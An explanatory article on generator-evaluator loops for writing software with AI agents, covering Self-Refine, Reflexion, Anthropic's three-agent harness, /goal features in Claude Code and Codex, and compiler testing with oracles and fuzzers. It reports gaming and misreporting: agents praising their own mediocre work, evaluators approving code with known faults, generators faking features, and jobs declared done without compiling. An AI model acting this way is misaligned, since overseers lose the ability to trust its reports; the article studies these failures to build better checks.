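# Generator-evaluator loops for writing software, and how much engineering work they replace

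## What a generator-evaluator loop is

A generator-evaluator loop uses AI models to produce software through repeated attempts. One model, the generator, writes code. An evaluator judges the code and returns a verdict, usually with criticism that the generator uses to write a new version. The loop stops when the code passes or the loop reaches its limit on time, money or attempts. The evaluator can be a program that runs the code and compares the results with the expected ones, a second language model that reviews the code, or both. Programmers use these loops for anything from a single function to a whole application, and since June 2026 they have often discussed them as "loop engineering".

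Ten lines of pseudocode hold the basic logic:

```
function loop(task, max_rounds):
    code = none
    feedback = none
    for round = 1 to max_rounds:
        code = generator(task, code, feedback)
        verdict, feedback = evaluator(task, code)
        if verdict == PASS:
            return code
    report that the budget ran out
    return code, feedback
```

Suppose the task is a Python function that returns the median of a list of numbers: the middle value, or the average of the two middle values if the list has an even length. The evaluator here is a test suite, a collection of automatic checks that run a program and compare its behaviour with what is expected. This one has two checks. In the first round the generator writes:

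```
def median(values):
    s = sorted(values)
    return s[len(s) // 2]
```

For the list 3, 1, 2 the function returns 2, which is right. For 4, 1, 3, 2 it returns 3, and the right answer is 2.5. The verdict is a fail, and the feedback is one line giving the input, the result and the expected result. The generator receives the task, its old code and that line, and in the second round it writes:

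```
def median(values):
    s = sorted(values)
    mid = len(s) // 2
    if len(s) % 2 == 0:
        return (s[mid - 1] + s[mid]) / 2
    return s[mid]
```

Both checks pass and the loop ends. The function still crashes on an empty list, but the loop can't detect the crash because neither check covers that case.

In practice the generator is usually an agent rather than a single call to a model. An agent is a language model that works in repeated steps with tools such as a file editor, a command line or a browser. The harness is the program and instructions around the models, which assign roles, pass files, run tools and determine when to stop; the pseudocode is a very small harness. Harness designers have to account for cost and for the context window, the limited amount of text a model can take into account at once. Providers charge for the text a model reads and writes by the token, about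 three quarters of an English word, so every round that sends old code and criticism back to the generator adds to the bill. In an existing project, the result is often a pull request, a set of proposed changes that people or other agents review before anyone merges them into the shared code.

A model judge is an evaluator that is itself a language model and gives its own judgement of the code. It can add requirements as well as enforce them, as in Anthropic's *Evaluator optimizer* (2024), a page of sample code that uses a model judge in a loop with almost the same structure. The task there is to write a stack, a list that adds and removes items at one end, with a quick way to look up its smallest element. The judge rated the first version "generally correct" and efficient but still returned "needs improvement", with requests for error messages, documentation and a check on invalid input.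 The second version included all three, and it also accepted only whole numbers, a restriction that was not in the task.

The sample also has no limit on rounds. It runs until the judge returns a pass, and the judge's instructions allow a pass only when it has no further suggestions, so a judge that always had another suggestion would keep the loop going forever. Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang's *Building effective agents*, the Anthropic essay that the sample accompanied, describes a maximum number of iterations as a common way to keep control of an agent.

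### Self-revision, separate evaluation and training

A model can also criticise and revise its own work. In *Self-Refine*, Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023) gave one model separate prompts to write a draft, criticise it and rewrite it, for at most four iterations. In one example, the model wrote a program that added the numbers from 1 to N one at a time. It then criticised the program as slow, suggested the formula N(N+1)/2 and rewrote the program to use it. On a larger set of such tasks, the share of programs that GPT-4 optimised rose from 27.3% to 36.0%.

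On mathematics problems, the same procedure raised GPT-4's score only from 92.9% to 93.1%. Madaan and colleagues traced the small gain to the criticism step. ChatGPT's feedback on 94% of the answers was that everything looked good, although about a quarter of its first answers were wrong. When an outside source indicated which answers were wrong, the gains rose above five points. The models could often repair a mistake once it was pointed out, but they had more trouble finding it.

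In March 2026, Anthropic described a harness for building whole applications and gave two reasons for using a separate evaluator. Agents tend to praise their own mediocre work, and it is easier to make a standalone evaluator sceptical than to make a generator critical of itself. Separating the roles doesn't remove the leniency by itself. If the same model fills both roles under different instructions, it presumably has the same blind spots in both.

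*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) gives some idea of what an outside check adds. In its experiment, GPT-4 wrote a function and up to six tests for it, and a program ran the tests. After a failure, the model wrote a short explanation of what had gone wrong, which it could read on the next attempt. On 50 hard Rust exercises, GPT-4 solved 60% with a single attempt and 68% with the full procedure. With tests but no explanations, it stayed at 60%. With explanations but no tests, it solved 52%, because it couldn't tell when to stop and went on editing code that already worked. Eight points is only four exercises, so the exact sizes deserve little weight, but it is easy to see why revising without a check would do harm.

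The tests in that experiment came from the same model as the code, and their quality varied. On HumanEval, a set of short Python exercises, the procedure raised GPT-4's score from 80% to 91%. On MBPP, a similar set, the score fell from 80% to 77%. Among the solutions that passed the model's own tests, 1.4% were wrong on HumanEval and 16.3% on MBPP. Shinn and colleagues attribute the different outcomes to this gap, because a wrong solution that passes ends the loop early, whereas a correct one that fails is at least reconsidered. Those rates come from a 2023 model writing very short functions, but the loop still depends on its evaluator when the model is better.

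Training a model on an evaluator's scores differs from running a generator-evaluator loop, although both can use the same tests. In reinforcement learning for code, developers let a model make many attempts, score each one with tests or a compiler, and adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make high-scoring attempts more likely. *A Survey of Vibe Coding with Large Language Models* (Ge, Mei and colleagues, 2025) traces this work from early systems that used unit-test results to later ones that added compiler feedback and finer-grained scores. A generator-evaluator loop does not change the weights. The generator carries information between rounds only as text, in its context window or in files on disk, and if that text is lost, the next job gains nothing from the earlier rounds. A bad test can do wider damage in training, where it can teach the model habits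 that affect other people's programs, than in a loop, where it spoils one program. A laboratory may well train a model on test results and then sell it to customers who run it in loops with their own tests.

### The comparison with generative adversarial networks

Anthropic took the idea for its March 2026 harness from generative adversarial networks, or GANs, and the words "generator" and "evaluator" invite the comparison anyway. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, introduced them as a way to train two neural networks against each other. The generator G turns random noise z into a sample, such as a picture of a handwritten digit. The discriminator D receives a sample and estimates the probability that it came from the real data and not from G. Their analogy was a team of counterfeiters and the police. Formally, the two networks play a game over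 one quantity:

$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{data}}}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z \sim p_z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))]$$

The first term is large when D gives real samples x a high probability of being real, and the second is large when D gives the generator's fakes a low probability of being real. Training alternates between changing D's weights to increase the sum and changing G's weights to decrease it. In theory, the game ends when G reproduces the real data exactly and D outputs one half for every sample because it can no longer tell real samples from fakes.

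A software loop resembles a GAN in having one part that produces and another that judges, but in little else. The loop changes no model weights. Its generator receives text or test results, whereas a GAN's generator receives a gradient, an exact numerical direction in which to adjust. A GAN's discriminator improves along with its generator, but a loop's evaluator stays the same until someone rewrites its instructions or adds tests. Training rewards a GAN's generator for pictures that the discriminator misclassifies, and this is how the pictures improve. When a loop's evaluator wrongly passes code, the result is broken software that has been approved. The proof by Goodfellow and colleagues that GAN training converges under idealised conditions does not carry over to software loops, and Shinn and colleagues list the lack of any formal guarantee of success among the drawbacks of their own method.

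### From the first papers to "loop engineering"

*Self-Refine* and *Reflexion* both appeared in March 2023, and their measurements are now out of date. In a December 2024 essay for Anthropic, Schluntz and Zhang named the pattern "evaluator-optimizer". One model call generates a response, and another evaluates it and gives feedback, in a loop. They classed it as a "workflow", whose steps a programmer has fixed, as opposed to an agent, which chooses its own steps. They gave two signs that the pattern suits a task: the model's responses demonstrably improve when a human articulates feedback, and a model can give similar feedback. Their examples were literary translation and complex search. They discussed code elsewhere in the essay, as a field where agents do well because automated tests can verify the result. Later harnesses combine workflows and agents by using agents as both generator and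 evaluator within a fixed loop.

A much cruder loop became popular in the meantime. The developer Geoff Huntley demonstrated the "Ralph Wiggum" technique at a meetup in June 2025 and published it that July (Dex, 2026, *A Brief History of Ralph*). It is one line of shell script that repeatedly feeds the same prompt file to a coding agent. The script has no evaluator and no stopping rule, so any checking is up to the agent. Huntley told the meetup about "overbaking", in which loops that run too long add strange things nobody wanted, such as support for post-quantum cryptography. Dex thinks the point of the technique is to cut the work into small pieces and give each one a fresh context window, and that people who admire the endless running miss this. His own results were mixed. He had one loop write specifications from half a page of notes and another write the program, and he read neither.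 The specifications were "way off base", and the program built from them was bad. His colleagues liked the result of a six-hour run that tidied up an existing codebase, but it soon conflicted with other changes and they never merged it.

By September 2025 the programmer Simon Willison was calling the design of such loops a "critical" skill (Willison 2025, *Designing agentic loops*). Software Mansion's *Designing Loops* traces the idea's use as a slogan to two remarks in June 2026. On June 2, Boris Cherny, the head of Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, said that he no longer prompts Claude and that his job is to write loops that do. On June 7, Peter Steinberger, the creator of the agent OpenClaw, told developers in a post to do the same. The same day, Osmani (2026), in *Loop Engineering*, defined loop engineering as "replacing yourself as the person who prompts the agent".

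Addy Osmani's version of the loop adds scheduled jobs that look for work, separate copies of the code so that parallel agents don't overwrite each other, written project knowledge, connections to outside tools, and a file that records progress between runs. He still considers the split between the agent that writes and the agent that checks the most useful part of the structure, because the loop runs unattended. He advocates loops cautiously, saying that "done" is "a claim and not a proof" even with a separate checker, and he warns about token costs.

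The slogan also covers loops that have no evaluator. Anthropic's *Loop engineering* (2026) defines loops as "agents repeating cycles of work until a stop condition is met" and sorts them into four kinds by what starts and stops them. An agent that summarises a team's messages every morning counts as a loop under this definition. The kind closest to a generator-evaluator loop is the goal-based loop, which both Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex offer through the /goal command. The user writes a finishing condition, for example that all tests in a certain folder pass. According to Anthropic's documentation, a small separate model in Claude Code reads the conversation after each turn and returns "not yet met", "met" or "impossible", with a reason that guides the next turn.

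This addresses a common failure. VentureBeat described a job that an agent treated as finished although several pieces of the code had never been compiled, and nobody noticed for days. But the small model runs no commands and opens no files, so it can judge only what the working agent has displayed. Osmani (2026) warns in *Practical Loop Engineering* against mistaking it for a check on quality.

Armin Ronacher, who works on a harness called Pi, is sceptical of loops, although he uses them and expects them to win. *The Coming Loop* (Ronacher, 2026) distinguishes the loop inside every coding agent, which ends when the model stops and a person reviews the result, from an outer loop, in which the harness determines whether the work is finished. He has had good results with outer loops for translating code between languages, performance experiments and security scanning, but not for code that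 has to last. In his experience, models tend to respond to each local failure by adding another local defence, and a loop repeats this until the program looks sturdier but is harder to understand. He gives no measurements, but neither do Cherny and Steinberger, whose enthusiasm also rests on personal experience, and Cherny runs the product he recommends.

Ronacher and the Claude Code team also disagree about what makes a task suitable. The team favours conditions a machine can check exactly, such as a number of passing tests. Ronacher thinks a rough signal from a model judge is often enough to drive another round. He cares more about whether the task is a mechanical translation, or whether anyone will have to maintain the code afterwards. If he is right, even a perfect test suite would not make loops a good way to write a long-lived system, unless the tests could measure how easy the code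 is to understand and change.

These loops raise two questions that have to be answered separately. The first is how reliable the evaluator is, which depends on how often it passes wrong code, how often it fails correct code, and whether the generator can get a pass without doing the task. The second is whether the loop replaces the work of engineers. Ronacher expects some startups to do with five people what used to take fifty. Andrew Ng, who calls loop engineering a "hot buzzphrase", places the coding loop inside two slower ones in *Three Key Loops for Building Great Software* (2026). An agent writes and tests code every few minutes, a developer reviews the product every hour or so and changes the specification, and outside users react to it, which can take days. Ng reports that agents now do much of the bug-finding he used to do himself. He thinks people will keep deciding what to build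 for as long as they know things about the users and the setting that the AI system does not.

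## How a full loop builds an application, step by step

In *Harness design for long-running application development*, Prithvi Rajasekaran (2026) of Anthropic's Labs team describes the March 2026 harness inspired by GANs. It turns a request of one to four sentences into a working web application without human help, using three agents: a planner, a generator and an evaluator. The article gives the costs of its main runs, the faults the evaluator found and some it missed, so readers can follow the loop closely.

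### An experiment with web pages

Rajasekaran began with the design of web pages, where no test suite can settle whether the result is good. Without special instructions, Claude, Anthropic's family of models, tended to produce safe and forgettable layouts. Models don't answer consistently when asked whether a page is beautiful, so Rajasekaran wrote a rubric, a list of criteria by which a model judge scores the output. It had four entries:

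- Design quality: whether the colours, type, layout and images form a coherent whole with a mood of its own.
- Originality: whether the page shows deliberate choices. Unmodified stock components fail, and so do purple gradients over white cards, a familiar sign of AI-made pages.
- Craft: whether the spacing, contrast and sizes of type are technically sound.
- Functionality: whether people can find the main actions and complete tasks without guessing.

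The rubric gave design quality and originality more weight than craft and functionality, because Claude already did well on the last two. Both agents received the rubric, and the evaluator also received examples with detailed score breakdowns. These examples brought its judgement closer to Rajasekaran's taste and made its scores drift less from one round to the next.

In each round, the generator wrote a page and the evaluator opened it with Playwright, a tool that lets a program operate a browser. The evaluator moved around the page, took screenshots, scored each criterion and wrote a critique. The generator then refined the design if the scores were going well, or started again with a different look if they weren't. Rajasekaran ran 5 to 15 rounds for each page, and a full run could take four hours.

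The scores rose over the rounds and then levelled off, with room left for improvement. The pages became more complicated as the generator responded to criticism. Later versions were generally better, but Rajasekaran regularly preferred one from the middle of a run to the last, so a harness that keeps only its final version would sometimes throw away the best one.

The loop spent nine rounds on a polished but conventional dark page for a Dutch art museum. In the tenth, the generator discarded it and built a three-dimensional room with a checkered floor, pictures on the walls and doorways to other galleries. In the talk *How to Build Agents That Run for Hours (Without Losing the Plot)*, Prabaker and Wilson (2026), of Anthropic's Applied AI team, argued that separate roles make such restarts easier because the critic has no work invested in the old design. That may be so, but the generator also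 had explicit instructions to change direction when a design wasn't working.

Some of the improvement came from the rubric rather than the loop. Even the first versions, written before any feedback, were noticeably better than pages made without the rubric. Its line about the best designs being "museum quality" pushed the pages towards one style. The rubric instructed the generator as well as setting the evaluator's standard, so a before-and-after comparison that adds the rubric and the evaluator together would credit the evaluator with some of the rubric's effect on the generator.

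### The specification and the sprint contract

Whole applications needed more structure. The main demonstration used Claude Opus 4.5 and a one-sentence prompt. The prompt asked for a program for making simple two-dimensional games, with a level editor, an editor for sprites (the small images that represent characters and objects), behaviours for the characters, and a mode for playing the games.

The planner expanded this sentence into a specification of 16 features, spread over ten separate chunks of work called sprints. It added animation, music, sound effects and links for sharing finished games. It also added an AI assistant for drawing sprites and designing levels, because Rajasekaran had told it to look for places to put AI features. The planner described the product and its general technical design but left the details of the code open, because Rajasekaran worried that a wrong detail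 at this stage would carry over into everything built on it.

A specification this general is hard to test, so the generator and the evaluator negotiated a "sprint contract" before each sprint. The generator proposed what it would build and how to check that it worked. The evaluator could object that the plan was too large, that the tests were weak or that it had overlooked unusual cases. They revised the proposal until they agreed, before the generator wrote any code. The contract for the third sprint, which covered the level editor, had 27 criteria. One required that dragging the rectangle tool across an area fill it with the selected tile.

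The generator and the reviewer won't always agree on a plan. *Multi-Paradigm Agent Interaction in Practice* (2026) describes a similar mechanism in another framework, buddyMe, and reports a trial on five tasks. Three plans passed the first review. The plan for a blog post passed the second, after the reviewer noticed a missing step for making charts. The plan for a dashboard never passed, and after three rounds the system went ahead with the generator's latest version. The scores in this trial grade the plans and not the finished work, so they can't show whether contracts lead to better programs.

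The agents in Rajasekaran's harness communicated through files. One agent wrote a file, and the other replied in the same file or in a new one. Prabaker and Wilson's team also tried showing the evaluator a record of the generator's work, but they preferred a structured handoff. An evaluator that reads the generator's reasoning can also pick up its mistaken confidence.

### The build and the test

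The generator worked on one feature at a time. It wrote the interface, server and database code, saved versions with git, and checked its own work before handing it over. The evaluator then used Playwright to click through the running application as a user would, and also tested the server's responses and the database's state. It graded the sprint on product depth, functionality, visual design and code quality. Each criterion had a minimum score, and if the sprint missed any of them, it failed and the generator received a detailed report. Averaging the scores could have let a sprint with a broken feature pass because its interface looked good.

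Rajasekaran published three of the faults from the game-maker run:

- The rectangle tool placed tiles only where the drag started and ended. The code for filling the area existed, but releasing the mouse button didn't trigger it properly.
- The Delete key didn't remove a selected character. The code required two variables to be set, and clicking on a character set only one of them.
- A request to reorder the frames of an animation failed. The server checked its address patterns in order, matched the word "reorder" to the pattern for a frame number, and returned an error because the word wasn't a number.

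Prabaker said the fault in the address patterns had passed the unit tests, which check small pieces of code separately. Prabaker also said the evaluator should report what is wrong and leave the diagnosis to the generator, but the published reports include diagnoses. The one about the Delete key, for example, gives the file, the line and a corrected condition. This is useful if the evaluator is right, but a wrong diagnosis could presumably lead the generator to the wrong part of the code.

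### One agent against three

For comparison, Rajasekaran gave the same sentence to Opus 4.5 working alone. That run took 20 minutes and cost $9. The full harness took six hours and cost $200, figures that Prabaker repeated in the talk.

The single agent's program looked reasonable at first. It had the editors, and the characters appeared on the screen in play mode, but they didn't respond to the keyboard. The connection between the characters' definitions and the code that ran the game was broken, and nothing in the interface showed where. In the program from the full harness, Rajasekaran could move a character and play, but the evaluator had missed or let pass some faults. The character overlapped with a platform after jumping onto it, and a wall too high to jump over blocked the level. Nothing in the interface showed that a user had to create sprites and characters before filling a level.

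The difference is large, but these are single runs, and their author judged them knowing which was which. They also don't isolate the evaluator's effect, because the full harness had a planner with access to design guidance, worked from a much longer specification and cost 22 times as much. If a person had pressed an arrow key in the $9 version and told the agent that nothing moved, the agent might have produced a playable game for a few dollars more. Prabaker presented the full harness as an expensive experiment, not an efficient way to build an application.

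An open-source imitation called Harnessa attempted a more controlled comparison in March 2026, with the older Claude Sonnet 4 and five smaller tasks. It was meant to give a single agent and a group of three the same model, task and budget, but the software didn't report how many tokens each used. The single agent passed three tasks. The three agents passed four, but took about 1.8 times as long in total. These passes are less reliable than they sound because the evaluator decided them, and in both arrangements it gave 8 out of 10 for functionality to a TypeScript feature that failed half of its 22 tests.

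The two arrangements had different outcomes on one task, building a notification system for a web application. The three agents passed it in the first round, before the evaluator had given the generator any feedback, so the difference must come from the planner's specification or from luck. Feedback did help on another task, adding tags to a to-do list, where the evaluator rejected the first version with an average score of 3.25 and accepted the second with 8.0. But the single agent's only version of that program had scored 8.5. Either the evaluator was lenient with the single agent, as Harnessa's write-up suggests, or the three agents started with a worse program and spent a round catching up. One main run per task in each arrangement is too few to tell which.

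### Tuning the evaluator

Rajasekaran's evaluator was also lenient at first. It found real faults, then dismissed them as minor and approved the work. It also tended to test each feature superficially, so subtler bugs got through. Rajasekaran read its logs for verdicts that seemed wrong and changed its instructions to address them. The grading seemed reasonable only after several rounds of this.

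Prabaker said the team sometimes has Claude scan the transcripts for the point where a run went wrong, but still prefers to read them in full. A summary may include a bad action but leave out the observation that made it seem sensible. For example, an agent using a browser sees only occasional still images and can miss everything that happens between them.

This tuning makes the evaluator agree more often with one person. Rajasekaran gives no count of wrong verdicts before or after it, so readers can't tell how much the evaluator improved. Small layout problems and bugs in deeply nested features still got through. The tuning also doesn't transfer automatically to other work. Prabaker hoped to capture weaknesses that recur across web applications, while Wilson said that an existing product needs an evaluator that knows the product's technology and conventions. Wilson thought the complete harness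 mainly suited new projects, unless a team customises and tests it extensively. When asked about internal use, Prabaker named no production tool that the harness had built from start to finish. Anthropic's developers do reuse parts of it, such as separate agents to write and check a repair.

### Context resets and compaction

A run of several hours can fill the context window. The harness can then use compaction, which replaces the earlier part of the conversation with a summary and lets the same agent continue, or a context reset, which ends the session and starts a new agent with an empty window. After a reset, the new agent's only record of the earlier work is the files the old agent left, so those files must contain what it needs to continue.

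An earlier Anthropic harness relied on resets. Its first agent wrote a list of features, each marked as passing or not, along with a progress file and a script to start the program. In each later session, an agent read these files, chose one unfinished feature, built and tested it, and saved the result. The feature list was in JSON, a structured data format, because the models were less likely to overwrite it than an ordinary text document.

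The resets dealt with what Anthropic calls "context anxiety", Claude Sonnet 4.5's tendency to wrap up work too early as it approached what it took to be its context limit. Compaction didn't fix this, because the same agent carried on without a clean start. The problem had largely gone away in Opus 4.5, so Rajasekaran used compaction alone. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) gives the same account and says that the resets had become "dead weight". In their talk, Prabaker and Wilson said the change came one model later, between Opus 4.5 and 4.6. The two matching written accounts are probably right.

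The newer models also handled compaction better. On BrowseComp, a benchmark of difficult web searches, Sonnet 4.5 stayed at 43% regardless of its compaction budget. With the same setup, Opus 4.5 reached 68% and Opus 4.6 reached 84%. Some of that difference may come from better searching rather than better summaries. Anthropic's *A harness for every task* (2026) warns that summaries can still drop unusual requirements and prohibitions. Prabaker and Wilson's harness guards against this by regularly giving the generator and the evaluator the original specification again.

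### What Opus 4.6 made unnecessary

Rajasekaran treats every part of a harness as an assumption about something the model can't do alone. When Opus 4.6 came out, some of those assumptions needed checking. Rajasekaran first removed much of the harness at once, but the results got worse and it was hard to tell which of the removed parts had mattered. Rajasekaran then removed one part at a time and checked how each removal affected the finished application.

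Sprints were no longer necessary because Opus 4.6 could build for over two hours without losing track of the task. The planner was still needed because without it, the generator started building straight from the prompt and produced an application with fewer features. The evaluator also remained, but it now tested the program after a complete build instead of after each sprint.

Rajasekaran tried the simplified harness on a request for a music-production program that runs in a browser. The run went through three rounds:

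| Phase | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | 4.7 min | $0.46 |
| First build | 2 h 7 min | $71.08 |
| First evaluation | 8.8 min | $3.24 |
| Second build | 1 h 2 min | $36.89 |
| Second evaluation | 6.8 min | $3.09 |
| Third build | 10.9 min | $5.88 |
| Third evaluation | 9.6 min | $4.06 |
| Total | 3 h 50 min | $124.70 |

The first evaluation praised the program's appearance but found that several central features were display-only. Users couldn't drag audio clips along the timeline, the instruments had no control panels, and the effects had no visual editors. The second evaluation found that the record button switched on and off without recording anything, and that users still couldn't split clips or resize them by dragging their edges. Rajasekaran doesn't report the third evaluation's findings.

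The three evaluations cost $10.39 in total, about 8% of the bill. The second and third builds, which responded to the evaluator's reports, cost another $42.77. Together, these made up a little over two fifths of the bill. The extra builds added features that were in the specification but that the generator had left out or faked.

The finished program had a working arrangement view and mixer, and Rajasekaran put together a short piece of a song by instructing its built-in agent. It was still far from professional software. When the team listened to the music, they thought it was poor. The evaluator could operate every control but couldn't hear the result, so more rounds with the same evaluator would not have fixed that.

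Rajasekaran concluded from these runs that an evaluator is worth its cost when the task is beyond what the current model does reliably alone. The applications were near that limit for Opus 4.5, and the evaluator caught significant problems throughout. Opus 4.6 could do many of the same tasks reliably alone, so the evaluator only added expense on those, but it still helped with the hardest parts of a build.

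The rule is sensible but hard to apply in advance. The single agent's game maker looked finished until somebody tried to play a game. A developer who had assumed the model could handle the task would have skipped the check that showed otherwise. A team could run the evaluator on a sample of its usual tasks and drop it for those where it stops finding real faults, but it would have to repeat the test with every new model.

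### Advice for later models

Anthropic mostly advises fewer added checks for its later models. Its July 2026 guide to Claude Opus 5 says that the model verifies its own work without being told to. The guide tells developers to delete instructions such as "use a subagent to verify" (a subagent is a helper agent that the main one starts). It says that such instructions make Opus 5 check too much, and that removing them saves tokens with no loss in quality. The guide extends this advice to older harnesses that add separate verification steps, a description that fits Rajasekaran's evaluator. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* reports that the company also cut over 80% of the standing instructions in Claude Code for Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5 without a measurable loss on its coding evaluations.

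The advice for Fable 5 is different. *Claude Fable 5 Prompting Guide* (2026), a summary of Anthropic's recommendations from June, says that long tasks should use independent subagents, not only self-criticism, to check the work against the specification. Anthropic describes Fable 5 as particularly effective at work that would take a person hours, days or weeks, so task length may explain the difference. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, one user, Corwin, found that Fable 5 actually played the game it was supposed to test, whereas Opus had "phoned in the playtest".

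All of this fits Rajasekaran's rule, with the range of work a model can do reliably alone growing again. But the evidence is guidance on writing prompts and one user's experience, not a repeat of the game-maker comparison. To show whether the model's own checks are enough, someone would need to run Opus 5 with and without a separate evaluator on tasks that are hard for it.

### Loop features in Claude Code and Codex

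Developers no longer have to write a harness to run a loop. OpenAI added the /goal command to Codex on April 30, 2026, and Willison (2026), in *Codex CLI 0.128.0 adds /goal*, called it OpenAI's version of the Ralph loop. Claude Code's /goal followed on May 12, according to the website Mythos. The two commands look alike but use different methods to determine when the work is done.

In Codex, the agent that does the work also decides when it is done. OpenAI's *Prompting* says that the goal's text is both the starting prompt and the completion criteria. *Codex CLI /goal* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that between turns, the harness prompts the agent to break the goal into testable parts and check each one against files, command output or test results. When the token budget is nearly gone, the harness instead prompts the agent to summarise its progress and the remaining work rather than start anything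 new. OpenAI's *Follow a goal* says that Codex stops when it is "confident" that it has met the condition, and recommends treating the run as a background task that needs no monitoring, which relies heavily on the agent's assessment of its own work.

In Claude Code, the small separate model makes the decision and relies on the working agent for evidence. Anthropic's *Keep Claude working toward a goal* therefore recommends stating a measurable end state and how to prove it, such as with a test command that finishes without errors. A user can also add restrictions, such as leaving other test files unchanged, or a limit, such as 20 turns. If the agent goes several turns without using tools, Claude Code stops the loop and returns control to the user.

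For a stricter check, a developer can use a Stop hook, a script that runs whenever the agent tries to finish. The script can run the tests and block the agent from stopping until they pass. According to Anthropic's best-practice guide, Claude Code lets the agent stop anyway after eight blocks in a row. The guide also suggests having a fresh model try to refute the result.

Dynamic workflows, which Anthropic released in late May 2026, are the closest of these features to Rajasekaran's harness. Claude writes a script that starts other agents, passes results between them and decides when to repeat a step. The script can assign a separate agent to look for flaws in each piece of work. It can also repeat a mechanical check. One sample request in Anthropic's *Orchestrate subagents at scale with dynamic workflows* is to keep fixing type errors until none remain or two rounds in a row make no progress.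 A run can involve dozens or hundreds of agents and uses more tokens than an ordinary session. The feature's developers note in *A harness for every task* that most coding tasks don't need five reviewers.

OpenAI also documents a scored loop for Codex, which combines a test script with a model judge. Vaughan's *Scored Improvement Loops with Codex CLI* describes an agent that makes one focused change, runs both evaluations, records the scores and repeats until both exceed 90%. The loop suits work whose quality is a matter of degree, such as a drawing or a page layout. Vaughan recommends using a different model as the judge where the budget allows, because a model may give its own work higher scores.

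| Feature | What judges the work | Can the judge run the program? | What ends the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code /goal | A small separate model | No | The condition is met or impossible, or an error needs the user |
| Claude Code Stop hook | The user's script or prompt | Yes, with a script | The check passes, or eight blocks in a row |
| Claude Code dynamic workflow | Agents or commands chosen in the script | Yes | A condition in the script |
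| Codex /goal | The working agent | Yes | The agent's own verdict, an obstacle it can't resolve, or the token budget |
| Codex scored loop | A test script and a model judge | Yes, through the script | Both scores exceed the target |

Neither /goal command supplies the planner or the sprint contract. OpenAI's instructions tell users to treat the goal as a contract, with "done" defined before the work starts, but the user has to write it or work it out with the agent. If the condition for the game maker had been only that the program builds and opens without errors, the broken $9 version could have passed. To catch the fault, the condition would have had to require that an arrow key moves the character in play mode, and in Claude Code the agent would have had to press the key and show the result.

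## Evaluating code by running it

A program can check that the game maker opens without errors, and it can also check that an arrow key moves the character. Neither check needs a model's opinion. Automatic evaluators vary a great deal in what they can detect, though:

| Evaluator | What goes in | What comes out | What it can't detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compiler or type checker | Source code | Errors, usually with line numbers | Wrong behaviour in code that follows the language's rules |
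| Test suite | The program, chosen inputs and expected results | Passes and failures | Faults on inputs nobody chose |
| Fuzzer | The program and a stream of random inputs | Inputs that cause a crash or break a stated rule | Wrong results that break no rule |
| Comparison with an oracle | The same input for two programs | Inputs on which they differ | Faults that both share |
| Numeric score | The program and a benchmark | A number, such as running time | Any quality the number leaves out |

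A compiler or type checker reads the code before it runs, so it is quick and makes a good first check. It would still accept the faulty first version of the median function, which is valid Python and returns a number. In *Zero-Degree-of-Freedom LLM Coding using Executable Oracles* (2026), John Regehr, a computer scientist who builds testing tools, stresses the wording of these tools' messages. A warning that gives the column as well as the line is easier for an agent to act on. Regehr also wants checks that are fast, give the same result every time and run inside the agent's sandbox.

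### Tests written for agents

In early 2026, Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic had 16 parallel agents running Claude Opus 4.6 write a C compiler that could build the Linux kernel. The loop was close to the Ralph technique and had no separate model judge, so the tests had to keep the agents on course. Carlini writes in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* that he spent most of his effort on the tests and the rest of the agents' environment. He thinks the tests must be "nearly perfect", because an agent will otherwise solve the wrong problem. He collected existing compiler test suites, wrote build scripts for open-source packages, and added tests whenever he saw the agents repeat a mistake.

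Test output that suits a person can be bad for an agent. Thousands of lines fill the context window, so Carlini's harness printed a few lines and sent the rest to log files. The logs put the word ERROR and the reason for each error on the same line, so a text search would find both. The harness also calculated summary statistics in advance so the agents didn't have to.

Carlini's agents had no sense of time and would spend hours running tests if allowed to, so he added a fast option that ran a random 1% or 10% of the tests. Each agent got the same sample every time, so a new failure meant that something had broken. Different agents got different samples, so together they covered more of the tests. Sixteen independent samples of 10% would cover about 81% of the tests, and sixteen of 1% only about 15%, so a harness like this still needs occasional full runs.

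Late in the project, new features often broke old ones. Carlini responded by adding continuous integration, which runs the tests on every proposed change, and stricter rules against changes that broke working code.

### GCC as an oracle

A test suite with hundreds of separate failures is easy to divide among 16 agents. Compiling the Linux kernel was not easy to split up because it is one large task. Every agent hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' fixes.

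Carlini solved this with GCC, a compiler that already builds Linux correctly. His new harness compiled a random majority of the kernel's files with GCC and the rest with the new compiler. If the resulting kernel worked, the new compiler had compiled its files well enough. If the kernel failed, the harness recompiled some of the new compiler's share with GCC to narrow down the fault.

Suppose the new compiler compiles 64 files and the kernel doesn't start. The harness recompiles 32 of them with GCC and tries again. If the kernel now starts, the faulty file is among those 32. If it still fails, the other 32 include a faulty file. Six rounds of halving narrow the 64 files to one. Each agent starts from a different random selection of files, so the agents find different bugs and can work in parallel.

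Halving can fail when two files work separately but not together. For example, the new compiler's code for one file may pass data in a form that its code for the other doesn't expect. If the split puts one file in each half, both halves pass. Carlini needed delta debugging to find these pairs. This method removes small groups of files from the suspects, leaves a group out if the failure still occurs without it, and stops when removing any more files would make the failure disappear.

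The method requires a trusted program that does the same job, in pieces that can be swapped one at a time. A team that ports or replaces existing software may have one, but a team building a new product usually doesn't. The method also catches only errors that show up when the finished kernel is tested, so a wrongly compiled driver that never runs during the test would pass.

### Fuzzing

Regehr (2026) tested Carlini's compiler with Csmith and YARPGen, two fuzzers from his own research group that generate random C programs. YARPGen can compute what each program should print, but Csmith can't, so testers compile its programs with two compilers, or with two settings of one compiler, and compare the results. An earlier report found that Carlini's compiler silently produced wrong code for 14 of 101 Csmith programs and 5 of 101 YARPGen programs, although the compiler had passed large test suites.

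A random program that triggers a bug is usually too long to diagnose, so Regehr used another tool to cut each one down to a few lines. One reduced program divides 3,357,492,005 by 3, stores the result and prints it. He gave Codex, running GPT-5.3-Codex, the reduced programs, GCC and a second reference compiler. After 11 fixes, testing with about 200,000 new YARPGen programs and about 200,000 Csmith programs found no more wrong code.

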